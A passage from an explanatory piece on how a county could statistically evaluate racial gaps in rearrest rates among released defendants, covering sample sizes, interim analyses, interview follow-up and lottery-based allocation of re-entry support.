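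To limit false alarms, the county can divide the usual 5% risk equally among the three analyses. It then needs about 840 rearrests for an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 1.25. If about 10% of defendants have a new arrest within a year, a cohort of 9,000, half from each group, reaches that number by the second analysis.

The last two columns of the table show what the county would typically find if the true hazard ratio were 1.25 from the first day. The intervals are wide enough that all three in a column contain their true values at least 95% of the time.

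| Follow-up | Expected rearrests | Smallest ratio with 80% power | Absolute gap in points | Relative gap (ratio of shares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 440 | 1.36 | 1.1 (−0.03 to 2.1) | 1.24 (0.99 to 1.56) |
| 12 months | 860 | 1.25 | 2.0 (0.5 to 3.5) | 1.24 (1.06 to 1.45) |
| 24 months | 1,630 | 1.17 | 3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) | 1.22 (1.10 to 1.36) |

At six months, the county should report the gap and its interval and call the result inconclusive. At twelve months, it can conclude that a gap exists, but not that the gap exceeds 1 point. At 24 months, the whole interval is above 1 point, so the county should act. The absolute gap has more than tripled by then, but the relative gap has barely changed, so these results are not evidence that the underlying disparity grew.

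If waiting two years is unacceptable, the county needs a larger sample. Detecting a ratio of 1.25 at six months would take about 17,000 defendants. Florida's Broward County had 4,541 defendants in the low-risk group over two years, so a county that size would need about four years to assemble even a cohort of 9,000. Smaller counties would have to pool their data.

Arrest records alone won't explain the gap between the groups. The county should interview a random sample of people before release and after 3, 6, 12 and 24 months about housing, paid work, earnings and who they can turn to for help. With 500 people from each group, it could measure a gap in unstable housing to within about 6 percentage points. Interviewers should record the date of each change, because losing a home after an arrest can't have caused that arrest. The county should also record moves out of the state, returns to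 custody, and whether police or a victim initiated each arrest.

When money for rent or job support runs short, the county can offer places by lottery. This follows Zezulka and Genin's advice to randomise part of a policy so that others can evaluate it. Trials of re-entry support have mostly been too small to compare racial groups, but a lottery that continues for years could enrol enough people to do so. If rent support lowers rearrest rates by 3 percentage points in both groups, it is worth having but leaves the absolute gap between them unchanged. To narrow the gap, it has to help the disadvantaged group more or reach more of its members.
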